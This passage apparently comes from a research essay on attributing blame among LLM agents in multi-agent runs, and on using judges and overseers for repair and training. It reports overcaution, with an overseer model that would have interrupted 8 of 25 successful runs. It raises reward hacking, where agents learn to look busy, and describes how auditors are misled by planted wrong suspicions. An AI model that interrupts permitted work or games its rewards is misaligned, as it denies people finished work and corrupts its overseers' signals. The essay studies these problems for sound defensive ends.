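| Reward or train an agent | Don't penalize D | Penalize B only if B could have checked | The agent could have done better with what it knew |
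| Hold someone accountable | D had no duty to check | Depends on B's duty and access | Agreed rules about duty, knowledge and control |

Repairing a run does not require human-like judgment. Most people would find it odd to hold D responsible, but D's check is as good a repair as B's. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips a policy at step 5 and then issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and making it issue the right refund are both valid repairs. *HPFA* (2026), like the definition of a decisive error, counts only the earliest step where a repair is possible, so a developer who relied on it in the market report case would not discover that B's check had also failed.

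A developer deciding which component to change needs to know what keeps causing failures. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which replay varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately where possible. If B never checks because it can't open the accounts, replacing it with a better model won't help. People's habit of looking for someone to blame could therefore mislead a developer. It would still be useful to ask what another agent would have done in B's position, as people do when they consider whether a contributor was replaceable.

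When blame is used to train agents, it should take into account more of what people consider, because a penalty changes how an agent behaves next time. An agent penalized for something it couldn't have known or done may learn the wrong lesson. Penalizing D could teach agents to interfere in work nobody assigned them, while rewarding D equally for every team success could teach them to stay idle. But developers should be careful about copying people's preference for effort. People reward effort partly because it shows willingness, whereas an AI agent rewarded for effort could learn to look busy by writing more.

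Mistaken verdicts can also harm training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a phone agent with rewards from either a rule-based checker or one of three language-model judges. The checker was right 94.6% of the time on the relevant tasks, and the agent trained with it reached a success rate of 54.6%. With judges that were right 92.2% or 88.8% of the time, the agent reached only 39.9% to 45.4%. The experiment covered one environment, and the judges assessed success rather than fault, but a judge that often blames the wrong agent could do similar harm.

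Human-like judgment is most appropriate for holding someone accountable, because the verdict depends on duties and excuses that people have agreed on. In the theories of blame that Yu and colleagues draw on, an excuse can reduce blame without removing responsibility. D could have prevented the loss but had no duty to. B had that duty, but lack of access would be a good excuse. An AI agent also can't compensate the client, so a person or company has to be held accountable, such as whoever set up the work.

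Average human ratings are still a poor standard for this purpose. People judge decisions more harshly after a bad outcome. Carro and Lagnado found that people see whoever carries out a harmful plan as more of a cause than whoever made it, probably because the one who carries it out is closer to the harm. Courts and professional investigators have procedures meant to limit such errors, and a model that judges other agents should follow them where they exist.

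### Asking for repairs that can be tested

A developer can ask a judge to name a specific action as well as a culprit, which leaves less room for a plausible but wrong explanation. In *Counsel*, three experts reviewed the errors judges flagged. For the best judge, about 88% of the flags were in the right place, but only about 65% also came with a correct explanation. The experts didn't look for errors the judges missed.

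Replay can then expose harmful corrections, such as the changed refund that made the agent fail more often. A correction that works on one run can still do harm elsewhere, so Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) also test for this in *AECG*. Their system gives agents reusable instructions, called skills, and sometimes revises one after a failure. It puts the revised skill back into use only if the skill fixes the known failures and does no more than 5 percentage points worse than the old one on tasks that had gone well before.

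Judges should also be able to name several culprits, as the benchmark of In and colleagues allows. In the market report case, a judge that could name both A and B would give the developer two repairs to test, and correcting A's typing habits wouldn't make B's check more reliable. However, a judge that names everyone is useless, so developers have to penalize wrong names as well as missing ones. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) offers another way to record omissions by scoring the responsible agent separately from the faulty step. A judge can then name B even though the faulty step was the coordinator's decision to send the report.

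### Letting judges abstain

Sometimes the record doesn't show who was at fault. The system in *CARE* then keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes. Tian and colleagues use a stricter rule for deciding whether a failure should count against a skill. Two judges examine the failed run separately, and either may abstain. The failure counts only if

- neither judge abstains,
- both name the same skill, which an agent must actually have used in the run,
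- both say the problem arose at the same level, such as a single agent or the whole team, and
- their average confidence is at least 0.70.

Requiring two judges to agree protects less against false blame if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there are five suspects, and each judge is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. If the judges err independently, both are right in 36% of cases and both name the same wrong suspect in 4%, so 90% of the verdicts they agree on are right. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, but only 60% of their verdicts are right.

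Tian and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini for both judges, so the judges' errors probably overlap. Using different model families should help. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model from the same family corrected only a fraction of the errors that misleading cues had caused. But judges from different families can still rely on the same bad source. When Arslan repeated his main test with a Gemini auditor, the line naming a wrong suspect misled it about as much as it had misled the Qwen auditor.

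The threshold can also be met when one judge's confidence is only 0.45, because another judge's 0.95 can make up for it. Tian and colleagues' complete system did best in 11 of 12 comparisons with other methods, but they did not test it without the rule or measure how often the skills it blamed were really at fault.

Abstaining may make a faulty skill look more reliable than it is. Under their rule, a success counts in favor of the skills that agents used, but an unexplained failure counts against none of them.

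Judges are more likely to be independent if they form a view before seeing anyone else's. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a developer can withhold the conclusions. With the GPT-4.1 Mini agents, removing a wrong suspicion raised the Qwen auditor's accuracy by 41.2 points, and removing a right one lowered it by 14.7. Withholding suspicions therefore raises accuracy overall if more than 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or about 26%, of them are wrong. Developers can estimate that share from test cases with known faults.

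An overseer can't leave a question open, because the agent is waiting to act. If two overseers disagree about an irreversible action, the developer has to decide in advance whether the agent proceeds or waits for a person. Waiting is usually safer, but an overseer that often interrupts good work will soon do more harm than good. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Luna would have interrupted 8 of the 25 successful runs.
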